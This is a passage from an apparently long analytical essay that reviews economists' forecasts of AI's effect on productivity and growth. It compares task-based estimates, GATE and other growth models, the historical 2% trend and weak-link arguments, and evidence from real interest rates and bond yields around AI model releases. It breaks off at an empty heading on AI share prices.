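Cunningham compared fourteen forecasts from 2023 to 2025, several of which use Acemoglu's formula. Arnon keeps the 23% as the share of exposed tasks that firms will eventually automate, though the share rises somewhat over time. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) apply the method to 31 European countries in *AI and Productivity in Europe*, an IMF working paper that doesn't necessarily represent the IMF's views. Cunningham lists its main parameters as 19.9% exposure, 23% adoption and 27% labour-cost savings, though the paper also includes many other scenarios. Bergeaud and co-authors, writing for the European Central Bank (ECB), kept the formula but used GPT-4 to produce new ratings for nearly 17,000 tasks.

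Other studies change more. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula but choose the inputs from their own reading of the evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, assumes savings of 30% and models how cheaper output in one industry lowers costs in others. The investment bank Goldman Sachs starts from a list of work activities and estimates that AI could replace up to a quarter of current work. The figures for the last four studies below are as Cunningham reports them.

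| Study | Effect of AI | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% more TFP in ten years | US |
| Arnon | 1.5% higher TFP and GDP by 2035 | US |
| Misch and colleagues | about 1% higher productivity in five years | Europe |
| ECB | 2.9% to 3.5% higher productivity in ten years | euro area |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 pp more TFP growth a year | US |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 pp more TFP growth a year (median) | not tied to one country |
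| Goldman Sachs | about 1.5 pp more labour productivity growth a year | US |

Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu, but their median is about ten times his annual figure. The formula multiplies exposure, adoption and savings, so doubling all three makes the result eight times larger, and a reasonable person could double any one of them. Aghion and Bunel also made a historical comparison, which gave 0.8 percentage points a year if AI resembles the digital boom of the late 1990s and 1.3 if it resembles electrification in 1920s Europe.

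The agreement among the lowest estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. If three studies use the same 23% figure from computer vision and that figure is too low, all three estimates will be too low. High estimates also share inputs. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, took an AI boost of 1.5 points a year partly from Goldman Sachs and calculated that GDP would be almost 30% higher after a decade. Their model shows how a boost spreads through the economy but doesn't test whether 1.5 points is right.

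The higher estimates aren't forecasts of transformative AI either. Goldman Sachs compares AI with the electric motor and the personal computer, and expects it to boost growth only once businesses have adopted it widely. With past technologies, that took about twenty years from the original breakthrough. AEI's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) points out that most of the optimistic forecasts from banks and consultancies don't assume AI will match human workers at all kinds of work. They imply something like 3% growth rather than 30%.

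Twelve of the fourteen forecasts in Cunningham's table have AI adding less than three percentage points to annual growth, and the other two have it adding 18 and 30. The table mixes TFP, labour productivity and output, and some entries are scenarios rather than predictions, so the exact differences between entries mean little. But the gap between the twelve low forecasts and the two high ones is too wide for differences in measurement to explain. Both high forecasts come from models in which AI eventually does all the work that people do.

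### Whether the studies assume that AI stops improving

Cunningham has argued that many economists in effect assume no further AI progress. This is a largely fair description of where their inputs come from. A forecast for 2034 that uses savings from experiments with ChatGPT-3.5 accounts for little of the progress after that model.

The studies by Arnon and Acemoglu do allow AI to improve, but slowly, and mainly as a tool for people who keep their jobs. Arnon lets the average labour-cost saving grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades and the affected share of GDP grow from just under 10% to about 15%. Acemoglu tests cheaper AI chips and a larger productivity gain from programming, and still finds an effect of only about 0.9%. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* says economists often prefer to extrapolate from past capabilities and how fast they have changed. In 2012,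 for example, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in twenty years and inferred that human-level AI was a century or more away. That method also allows for progress, but it can fail badly if progress speeds up.

The claim is also about what economists put in their models, which may differ from what they believe. The economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected AI to far surpass today's systems by 2030, but still forecast that the economy would stay close to its trend.

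Acemoglu and the economists who followed him have a good defence. They set out to estimate effects over a decade or less, and firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Misch and colleagues look only five years ahead because, in Cunningham's summary, the framework doesn't capture long-term transformational effects. Others can check the inputs, as Arnon did in disputing the 20%, whereas any input for AI's capabilities in 2034 would be a guess. The economists also say what they omit. Arnon lists new products, new kinds of work and effects on innovation, and warns that better data could change the estimates significantly. Acemoglu writes that forecasting AI's macroeconomic effects is "extremely difficult" and will have to rest on speculative assumptions.

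This defence supports the calculation but not everything that people conclude from it. Acemoglu's summary describes the gain as "no more than" 0.66%. That is an upper limit if AI saves about as much per task as it did in 2023 and firms adopt it in about a quarter of the tasks it could help with, but AI's effect on the economy could be larger under other conditions.

Acemoglu expects hard tasks to hold AI back for at least a decade, while the economist Anton Korinek, as AI Frontiers describes his view, thinks that difficulty varies continuously and that AI will keep progressing to harder tasks. AI Frontiers suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay falls while pay for nurses, teachers and tradespeople holds steady, Acemoglu is probably right. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is spreading into the hard tasks too. This test would be slow, and a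 shortage of nurses could distort the results, but it would test the assumption that produces the small estimates of AI's economic effect.

### Models in which capability grows

Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in scenarios published in 2024, rank tasks by how much computation they require. In their model, computing power grows exponentially and AI takes over tasks in order of difficulty. If task difficulty has an upper limit and AI reaches it within twenty years, growth rises roughly tenfold, to about 18% a year, and wages eventually fall by about 85% as cheap machines replace scarce workers. If difficulty has no upper limit, people always have some tasks left to do, and the economy continues as usual.

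The 18% figure describes an economy that has reached full automation, not the average for the next ten years, although a table of annual effects can make it look like one. Acemoglu reports that GDP doubles over ten years in the same baseline scenario, which is about 7% growth a year.

#### GATE

The most extreme figure in Cunningham's table comes from GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025. GATE combines estimates of how much computing it takes to automate work with a standard model of investment and growth. With default settings, world output grows 30% a year by 2035. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investment can expand a workforce of AI systems much faster than a human population can grow, and output rises with it. Potlogea helped build GATE, and he and Ho were surprised by how little automation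 the model needs to produce rapid growth. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of economically useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI to do 50% to 70% of them.

In GATE, the tasks AI can't do hold the economy back, since a factory with automated design work still needs someone to fit the pipes. Growth usually still accelerates a lot when this effect is made much stronger. Potlogea and Ho also added three complications to make the model more realistic: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to automate, and workers can't move into the tasks that remain. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their peak.

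The weakest part of GATE is probably how it models investment. Its calculations imply that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while the largest commitments at the time were around $500 billion. The reasoning has some merit, since the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and a machine that could replace them would be worth a great deal. Potlogea and Ho suggest possible reasons why investors spent so much less, including expected regulation, the cost of robots and normalcy bias, and admit that investors may see something that the model gets wrong.

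Potlogea and Ho, who helped build GATE, call its default path "far too aggressive to be plausible" and think the 23% growth it projects for 2027 is extremely unlikely. Ege Erdil, the lead author, has said that he doesn't predict 30% average US growth over the next decade and that his own timelines for such growth are longer. They built the model to learn which mechanisms matter. Its results support Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that fairly ordinary growth models can produce explosive growth. Potlogea and Ho infer from this that near-certainty in either direction is a mistake. They find confident scepticism hard to rationalise, though they say it dominates the economics profession.

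Some models do fall into the gap in Cunningham's table. RAND used a growth model to compare AI as a set of specialised tools with AI as agents that can replicate themselves, and found that adopting agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Such results suggest that the gap reflects which questions economists had asked by 2025 more than it reflects a law of economics.

#### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

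*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It runs a task-based model from the same family as Acemoglu's to 2030 under three different assumptions about AI. The main inputs resemble his: how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, and how large the gains are on each task. The model also includes the share of AI use that replaces workers rather than helping them, the rate at which new tasks for people appear, and how hard it is for workers to change occupation.

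| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | less than 0.5 pp of extra growth by 2030; unemployment up 0.1 pp |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 4% fewer people in cognitive jobs |
| Extreme | 32% higher | growth of 15% a year by 2030; labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% |

Korinek and colleagues describe the modest result as only slightly above Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher than they would be without AI.

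Faster research contributes little to the 15%. In all three scenarios it raises labour productivity by well under 1%, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take time to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since they leave out some ways AI research could feed on itself. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics. The model doesn't assume that cheap tasks can easily make up for scarce ones, and it allows slightly less of this substitution than GATE does. Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, is known for arguing that tasks machines can't do restrain growth.

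The large number comes from assumptions about how fast AI takes over cognitive work and how large the gains are there. A task-based model can produce transformative growth within five years if it assumes sufficiently capable AI and rapid adoption, which counts against the idea that economists get small effects because their models can't produce large ones. But the extreme scenario assumes most of what Acemoglu doubts without showing that it is likely, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to any of their three scenarios.

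The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and its authors used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits when people take 15% growth seriously. Still, there are reasons not to dismiss the paper over this. It publishes its equations and an interactive version of the model, credits Acemoglu and others for comments on an earlier draft, and includes a scenario in which AI hardly matters. Anthropic's interest is more likely to affect which scenarios readers remember than to affect the algebra.

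Korinek and colleagues note that AI's fairly small effects on the labour market so far are consistent with two possibilities: the effects will stay modest, or the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. Almost all the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027, so the economic data can't yet show which is correct.

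## The argument from the long record of steady growth

A few years of data can't show whether AI will change the growth rate, so the best evidence that steady growth will continue comes from a much longer record. US income per person has grown about 2% a year since 1870, a rate that multiplies income by about 20 over 150 years. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) plots income per person against a line of constant 2% growth, and income never stays far from the line for long. It fell below the line in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War.

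Since the 1870s, when Thomas Edison was just starting his experiments with electric lighting, Americans have adopted the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the personal computer and the internet. Jones writes that apparently none of these changed the country's long-run growth rate. The managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay asks, on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), what someone in 1970 would have predicted on learning that computing power would become 100 million times cheaper. Many people would surely have expected growth to take off. Output per hour did grow faster in the late 1990s, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, but the burst soon ended.

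In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate and workers receive a roughly constant share of output. Trammell and Korinek report that these "Kaldor facts" have since held up well across industrialised countries and shaped much of modern growth theory. The Social Security actuaries rely on both when they project steady productivity growth and a stable labour share.

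This record is strong evidence for a forecaster. Anyone who predicted in 1900, 1930 or 1970 that the newest inventions would leave long-run growth at about 2%, rather than cause a lasting acceleration, was right.

### Why great inventions might not speed up growth

Jones suggests that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down, rather than raising it above a normal rate of 2%. In an earlier talk, Jones (2025) compared the economy to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

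Sustaining growth takes more and more research effort because ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that implies 10% more research effort eventually raises total factor productivity (TFP) by only about 3%. TFP in US business has grown about 1.2% a year since 1950. To maintain that rate, research effort has to grow about 3.75% a year (1.2 ÷ 0.32), doubling every nineteen years. Inventions have helped by giving researchers better tools. AI may be the latest such invention, and Jones describes a possible, though pessimistic, outcome in which it merely sustains 2% growth for a while longer.

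Even a very large one-time boost to research would have a limited effect. By the same estimate, ten times as much research effort would eventually make TFP about 2.1 times as high. That increase would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth if it took fifty years, or nearly 4 if it took twenty.

But this explanation also makes the record a less reliable guide to future growth. If growth held steady only because research effort rose fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, then the 2% rate depends on that balance, and a technology that kept multiplying research effort could push growth higher.

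In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure how much past growth depended on automation. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If US businesses had stopped automating additional tasks in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would have been lost. This supports the idea that growth needed continual automation just to keep going.

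The measurement behind these numbers is shaky, however. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the tasks in each industry and judge what fraction machines performed in each decade. If automation proceeded at half the speed the tool reported, their minimum estimate falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

### Weak links

Computers became 100 million times more powerful, but people did not become 100 million times more productive, because most work also requires things that computers don't supply. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) suggests that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on its weak links, the tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve".

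Suppose an economy produces only houses. Half of the cost is design and half is construction, and every house needs a fixed amount of each. AI then makes design free. If all the designers become equally good builders, the economy has twice as many builders and completes twice as many houses. Output can't rise further, however good the AI gets, because each house still takes the same amount of construction work. If the designers can't build, the number of houses doesn't rise at all.

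Most real production is more flexible. With unlimited free design, for example, builders might find ways to put up a house with less labour. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero the recipe is fixed, as in the example. At one or above, an infinite supply of a single task would be enough to make output infinite. For values in between, Jones and Tonetti show that if tasks with a share s of total costs become free, output is multiplied by

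(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

The increases in output are then:

| Tasks that become free | Share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of everything | 50% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3. At that value, if AI instantly and for free did every job a remote worker can do, the economy would be less than a fifth larger.

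This formula assumes that displaced workers stay idle, though. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by a further factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). Free cognitive work would then increase output by 78% instead of 19%. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since many displaced workers would be less productive in the remaining tasks. The difference matters for whether AI is transformative. Spread over fifteen years, a 19% gain would raise annual growth from 2% to a little over 3%, and a 78% gain would raise it to about 6%.

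The evidence for a low σ is fairly good. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of business income should have grown as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of US business income that goes to information technology rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. Studies of how easily businesses can replace labour with capital of all kinds mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ must be lower than these estimates, because the studies also capture the effect of automating new tasks.

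Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which displaced workers do move and AI speeds up research as well as production. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always do some essential task, income then becomes infinite before 2060, a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real. These figures come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. Jones's slides from May give slightly higher ones.

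The fast simulation is hard to take as a forecast because it begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. The slow one is closer to the official projections, but the model behind it doesn't imply that growth stays near 2%. Its long-run growth rate is

g = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. With population growth of 1% and their estimate of Φ = 0.95, long-run growth is 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to get there. A small error in Φ would change this a great deal. At 0.90, growth would eventually reach 9%, and above 1 it would have no limit. So in this model, weak links delay very fast growth but don't prevent it. Jones himself writes in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth is "distinctly possible".

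*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do.

### Slow adoption

New technologies also take a long time to spread. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the electrification of factories "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The big gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory to suit the work. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. He adds that self-driving cars were still spreading more than twenty years after a well-known American competition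 for them in 2005.

Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case for AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that adoption trails invention by decades in uses where mistakes are dangerous. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine how quickly AI has effects. For instance, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such obstacles as permanent, and they want to know how regulators could make trials faster. They criticise people who stop thinking once they have found the bottleneck.

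Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are also optimistic about AI's capabilities but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Their reasons include slow automation in parts of the economy, scarce physical inputs and continuing demand for services that people want from other people. But they think 4% to 5% is a much more reasonable baseline, more than double what CBO projects, so an argument against explosive growth is not necessarily an argument for 2% growth.

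Adoption lags are a good reason to expect fairly ordinary growth over CBO's ten-year budget window, but a weaker one over the 75 years that the Social Security actuaries have to consider. If AI takes as long as electricity did, its full effects would arrive in the 2070s, about 25 years before the end of the century.

### A longer record

The 2% trend cannot extend far into the past. US income per person was roughly $4,000 in 1870, in today's money. If it had also grown 2% a year before then, it would have been about $550 in 1770 and $76 in 1670, which is less than anyone could live on. Growth must have been much slower earlier and sped up at some point.

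World growth looks very different from the American record. Trammell and Korinek call constant growth a "recent historical anomaly" when seen over longer periods. They see no reason to insist that growth can't accelerate again, since it clearly did so with the industrial revolution.

A forecaster who wants a base rate therefore has to choose which period of history to use. Suppose they use only the past 150 years, which had no lasting break in growth, and start by treating every possible annual chance of a break as equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, then gives a 6% chance of a break in the next ten years and 33% in the next 75. If they instead count two breaks in about 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the rule gives 0.3% and 2.2%.

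The higher figures are probably overestimates, because few people would start out thinking a break every other year is as likely as one every thousand years. The lower ones rest on the assumption that the modern world, with its millions of researchers, is no more likely to produce a break than the Bronze Age was. Neither calculation uses any information about AI. The long record of steady growth makes a break within ten years look unlikely, but on its own it can't justify leaving the possibility out of a 75-year projection.

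### Why growth theory predicts acceleration

The theory that Erdil and Besiroglu favour explains both the ancient acceleration and the modern steadiness of growth. When income depended mostly on how much food people could grow, a larger population had more new ideas, which helped feed a still larger population. Each round of this loop made the next one faster. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children, because extra output no longer increased the population. Growth then settled at a rate in line with population growth.

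AI that can replace workers would restore the loop. A company can't use its profits to create more adults, but it can use them to build more AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as

Y = A × K^β,

where A is technology and K is the stock of machines, including AI workers. If doubling the number of machines doubles output, β is 1. A shortage of land or something else that investors can't produce would make it lower. They find that growth keeps accelerating if β plus the return on research effort is greater than 1. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.32 for research, β has to be above 0.68. So growth would still accelerate if doubling the number of machines raised output by only 74% (β = 0.8), even though ideas get harder to find.

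Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone, such as with AI research assistants, might not have this effect, since human labour would still limit production and research might face limits of its own.

Trammell and Korinek also show that steady growth can eventually lead to rapid growth. Suppose a machine can do everything a worker does but costs four times as much, and its price never falls. If wages grow 2% a year, the worker will cost as much as the machine after 70 years, and from then on companies will prefer machines. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point, even if nothing in current economic data suggests it's close. Their argument assumes that such a machine is possible at some cost and that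 wages keep rising until they reach that cost.

Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance that widespread automation and then explosive growth will happen by 2100. Because this estimate covers both events, the chance they give explosive growth once such AI exists must be higher. They cite a lower estimate from Tom Davidson, who gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against putting much confidence in their figure, partly because it applies economic models to conditions in which economists have not been able to test them. Trammell and Korinek describe the conditions for a transformation but do not estimate the probability that those conditions will be met.

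### Bottlenecks, regulation and ancient data

Sceptics can accept all of this theory and still doubt that it will apply. Moll and Imas agree that a textbook growth model easily produces an explosion, but they think several assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
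- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much of value.
- AI automates research and greatly speeds up technical progress.

If each of the five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But they aren't independent, because AI that could automate research could probably automate much other work too. Some of the conditions may also be unnecessary, since growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model can exceed 30% with no technical progress.

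The point about spending seems the most serious. As AI makes some goods very cheap, people may spend most of their money on what machines still can't provide, such as care from another person or a house in a particular place. The automated sector's output could then grow enormously even as the sector became a small part of the economy, much as computing has.

Natural resources are a weaker obstacle, at least at first. In Trammell and Korinek's calculation, land and other resources receive 5% of income. Without AI, capital receives 33%, and technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 1.5%. With full automation, capital's share rises to 95%, and the same progress produces growth of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 20%. It is hard to know whether resources would still receive just 5% of income, as this assumes, when the economy is hundreds of times larger. Sunlight brings more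 than 5,000 times as much energy to the earth's surface as people use. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would equal that amount in a little over thirty years. Explosive growth on earth couldn't last long in historical terms, but thirty years of it would make current budget projections useless.

Regulation could also hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu agree, but they doubt that governments could maintain the restrictions, because the incentives to use AI are strong and the cost of training it is falling. Stopping explosive growth everywhere would probably require lasting cooperation between countries. But an American budget office is concerned with US growth, which licensing rules for doctors, lawyers and builders could slow without any treaty.

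The ancient data are the weakest part of the case for acceleration. Nobody measured the Roman Empire's output, so historians have had to reconstruct it from scattered evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there is reasonable debate about how reliable such figures are and how well theories of gradual acceleration fit them. If the figures are wrong, the history of growth may contain one large jump around the industrial revolution instead of a long acceleration. Another jump would then be harder to predict, but there would still be a precedent for growth rising several-fold. The industrial revolution took generations, which shows how slow such a change can be.

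### Why the record can't settle the dispute

No earlier technology could do most of the thinking that people are paid for. Tractors replaced muscle and spreadsheets replaced arithmetic, but farm workers and clerks could move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Growth may have stayed at 2% because economies settle at about that rate whatever people invent, or because every invention left essential work to people, who improve slowly. Both explanations predict steady growth after 1870, so the record gives little reason to prefer one.

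The record is a better guide if AI leaves people a large share of the work. In that case AI would resemble electricity and computers, and growth might stay close to 2% or rise to the 4% or 5% that Moll and Imas suggest. The AI systems of 2026 still leave people that share. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had produced, and they see AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers pulling further ahead of its performance on open-ended ones. A forecaster who expects that gap to last has good reason to rely on the growth record of the past 150 years.

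The gap could close long before growth statistics showed it. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow simulation in three versions. In one, people must always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year. In another, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the third, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

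## What interest rates and share prices imply

If steady growth is the best-supported forecast, investors should expect it too. Long-term interest rates are a useful check on the forecasts of economists and budget offices because bond traders have no mandate from Congress and lose money when they are wrong. Traders don't publish growth forecasts, so economists have to infer traders' expectations from bond prices.

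### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates, meaning rates minus expected inflation, would rise if investors expected transformative AI. Someone who expects to be several times richer in twenty years has little reason to save now and some reason to borrow. If most people expect this, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. People who expect AI to wipe out humanity also have little reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates too.

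The simplest version of the argument is a formula known as the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth.

Impatience is the return people would want for waiting if their incomes weren't growing. Aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. At an aversion of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With impatience of 1%, the formula gives these real rates:

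| | 2% growth | 10% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion of 1 | 3% | 11% |
| Aversion of 2 | 5% | 21% |

A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 1% chance each year adds about one percentage point.

Fast growth should raise long-term interest rates today even if investors expect it to start decades from now. Suppose they were sure that the economy would grow 2% a year for twenty years and then 30% a year for ten. Growth would average 10.6% a year over the thirty years, so at an aversion of 1 the 30-year real rate should already be almost 12%.

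Chow and colleagues also looked for this link in past data. In the US, the UK, Canada and Australia, higher real yields on inflation-linked government bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. This finding rests on few independent observations. The US figures run from 1999 to 2022, which leaves at most four starting years for a 20-year comparison. But the researchers found similar results with surveys of growth expectations, and with real rates calculated from inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Earlier studies, many of which used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative relationship.

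### Real rates up to late 2026

Inflation-linked US government bonds pay a return on top of inflation, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. The 10-year real yield at auction rose 2.6 percentage points in the year before the AI boom, from −1.1% in November 2021 to 1.5% in November 2022 (MetaTrader, *United States 10-Year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) Auction*). ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. The yield has risen less than one point in the nearly four years since, reaching 1.9% in March 2026 (Enna, 2026, *10-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 1.896%*) and 2.4% in July (Tipswatch, 2026, *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%*).

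Halperin noted in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real yield was 2.75% at the end of March. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. By mid-August it was about 3%, according to Robertson's *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). The ordinary 30-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% in early October, then fell to 5.23% by 25 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026).

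For 2% growth and an aversion of 1, the formula gives a real rate of 3%, which matches current rates. The match is partly luck, because nobody knows the right values for impatience and aversion. But no plausible values would give a 3% rate if investors confidently expected 10% growth. Halperin thinks current rates show that investors don't confidently expect growth of 10% or 30% soon, but says an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect. Current rates are therefore consistent with both the official projections and the 4% to 5% growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable.

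AI may explain some of the rise in interest rates in 2026. Robertson reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, more than double their total for all of 2025. This borrowing can raise rates even if investors expect ordinary growth, because it increases demand for the same savings. Robertson also lists government deficits, expected rate increases by central banks and a strong economy as causes. In September, Phillips (2026, *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*) tied the sell-off in bonds to renewed fear of inflation. Yet Chinn (2026, *Is It Real?*) found that most of the rise in 10-year yields since February was in real yields. Inflation could still have contributed by leading investors to expect tighter monetary policy.

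Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). If that share applied to the whole increase from February to October, AI would have added about 0.2 percentage points. At an aversion of 1, investors would then have raised their growth forecasts by at most 0.2 points a year, far closer to CBO's 0.1 points than to transformative growth.

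High long-term yields may not be a sign that investors expect AI to speed up growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, attributes them to the budget deficit, and points out that they barely moved in early November, when AI shares fell sharply because investors worried about stricter rules for data centres. But one week is weak evidence, and a delay in building data centres might not change what anyone expects of the economy in 2050.

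### Bond yields around AI model releases

Many factors affect interest rates at once, so their level reveals little about AI in particular. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) looked instead at how US bond yields moved around 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. To see how often yields would move as much by chance, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year.

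The Ramsey rule predicts that yields would rise if new models made investors expect faster growth. Instead, yields fell around AI releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. For comparison, 30-year yields fell by almost 0.1 percentage points on the day in August 2026 when the Treasury announced larger purchases of its own long-term bonds, as Robertson and Gillison (2026) reported in *US 30-year Treasury yields drop from multi-year highs*. The declines around AI releases often began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

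Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the time of 17 of the releases and further away around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases when the date moved closer. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, random dates produced a result this large 0.7% of the time in the shorter window and 4% in the longer one. A second test, which shifted the yield data in time, gave 3% and 12%. The result holds if any single release is removed, but removing certain pairs or trios can make it statistically insignificant.

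In the simplest economic model, the fall in yields means that each release lowered either investors' forecasts of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the perceived yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these effects surprisingly large. Over 30 releases, the reductions in forecast growth would total 1.5 points, most of a 2% growth forecast. Real 10-year yields ended the period slightly higher than they began it, so either other forces pushed them up strongly or the effect of each release faded after the six weeks studied.

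Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider models in which good news about AI lowers yields:

- The gains may go mainly to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond yields expect to earn less. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes results from such a model by the economist Caleb Maresca. Growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
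- Wealthy people save more of their income, so an AI boom that enriches them could increase the demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth would make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, as Kung, Lustig and Paron propose in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren built on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study and found that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. This might fit the first explanation if investors expect free models to spread the gains more widely.

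Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The paper uses the term for any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, which could be much smaller than the effect of an industrial revolution. The results are evidence against the idea that bond investors ignore AI, but they can't show whether investors expect it to add half a percentage point to growth or ten.

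### What AI share prices can show

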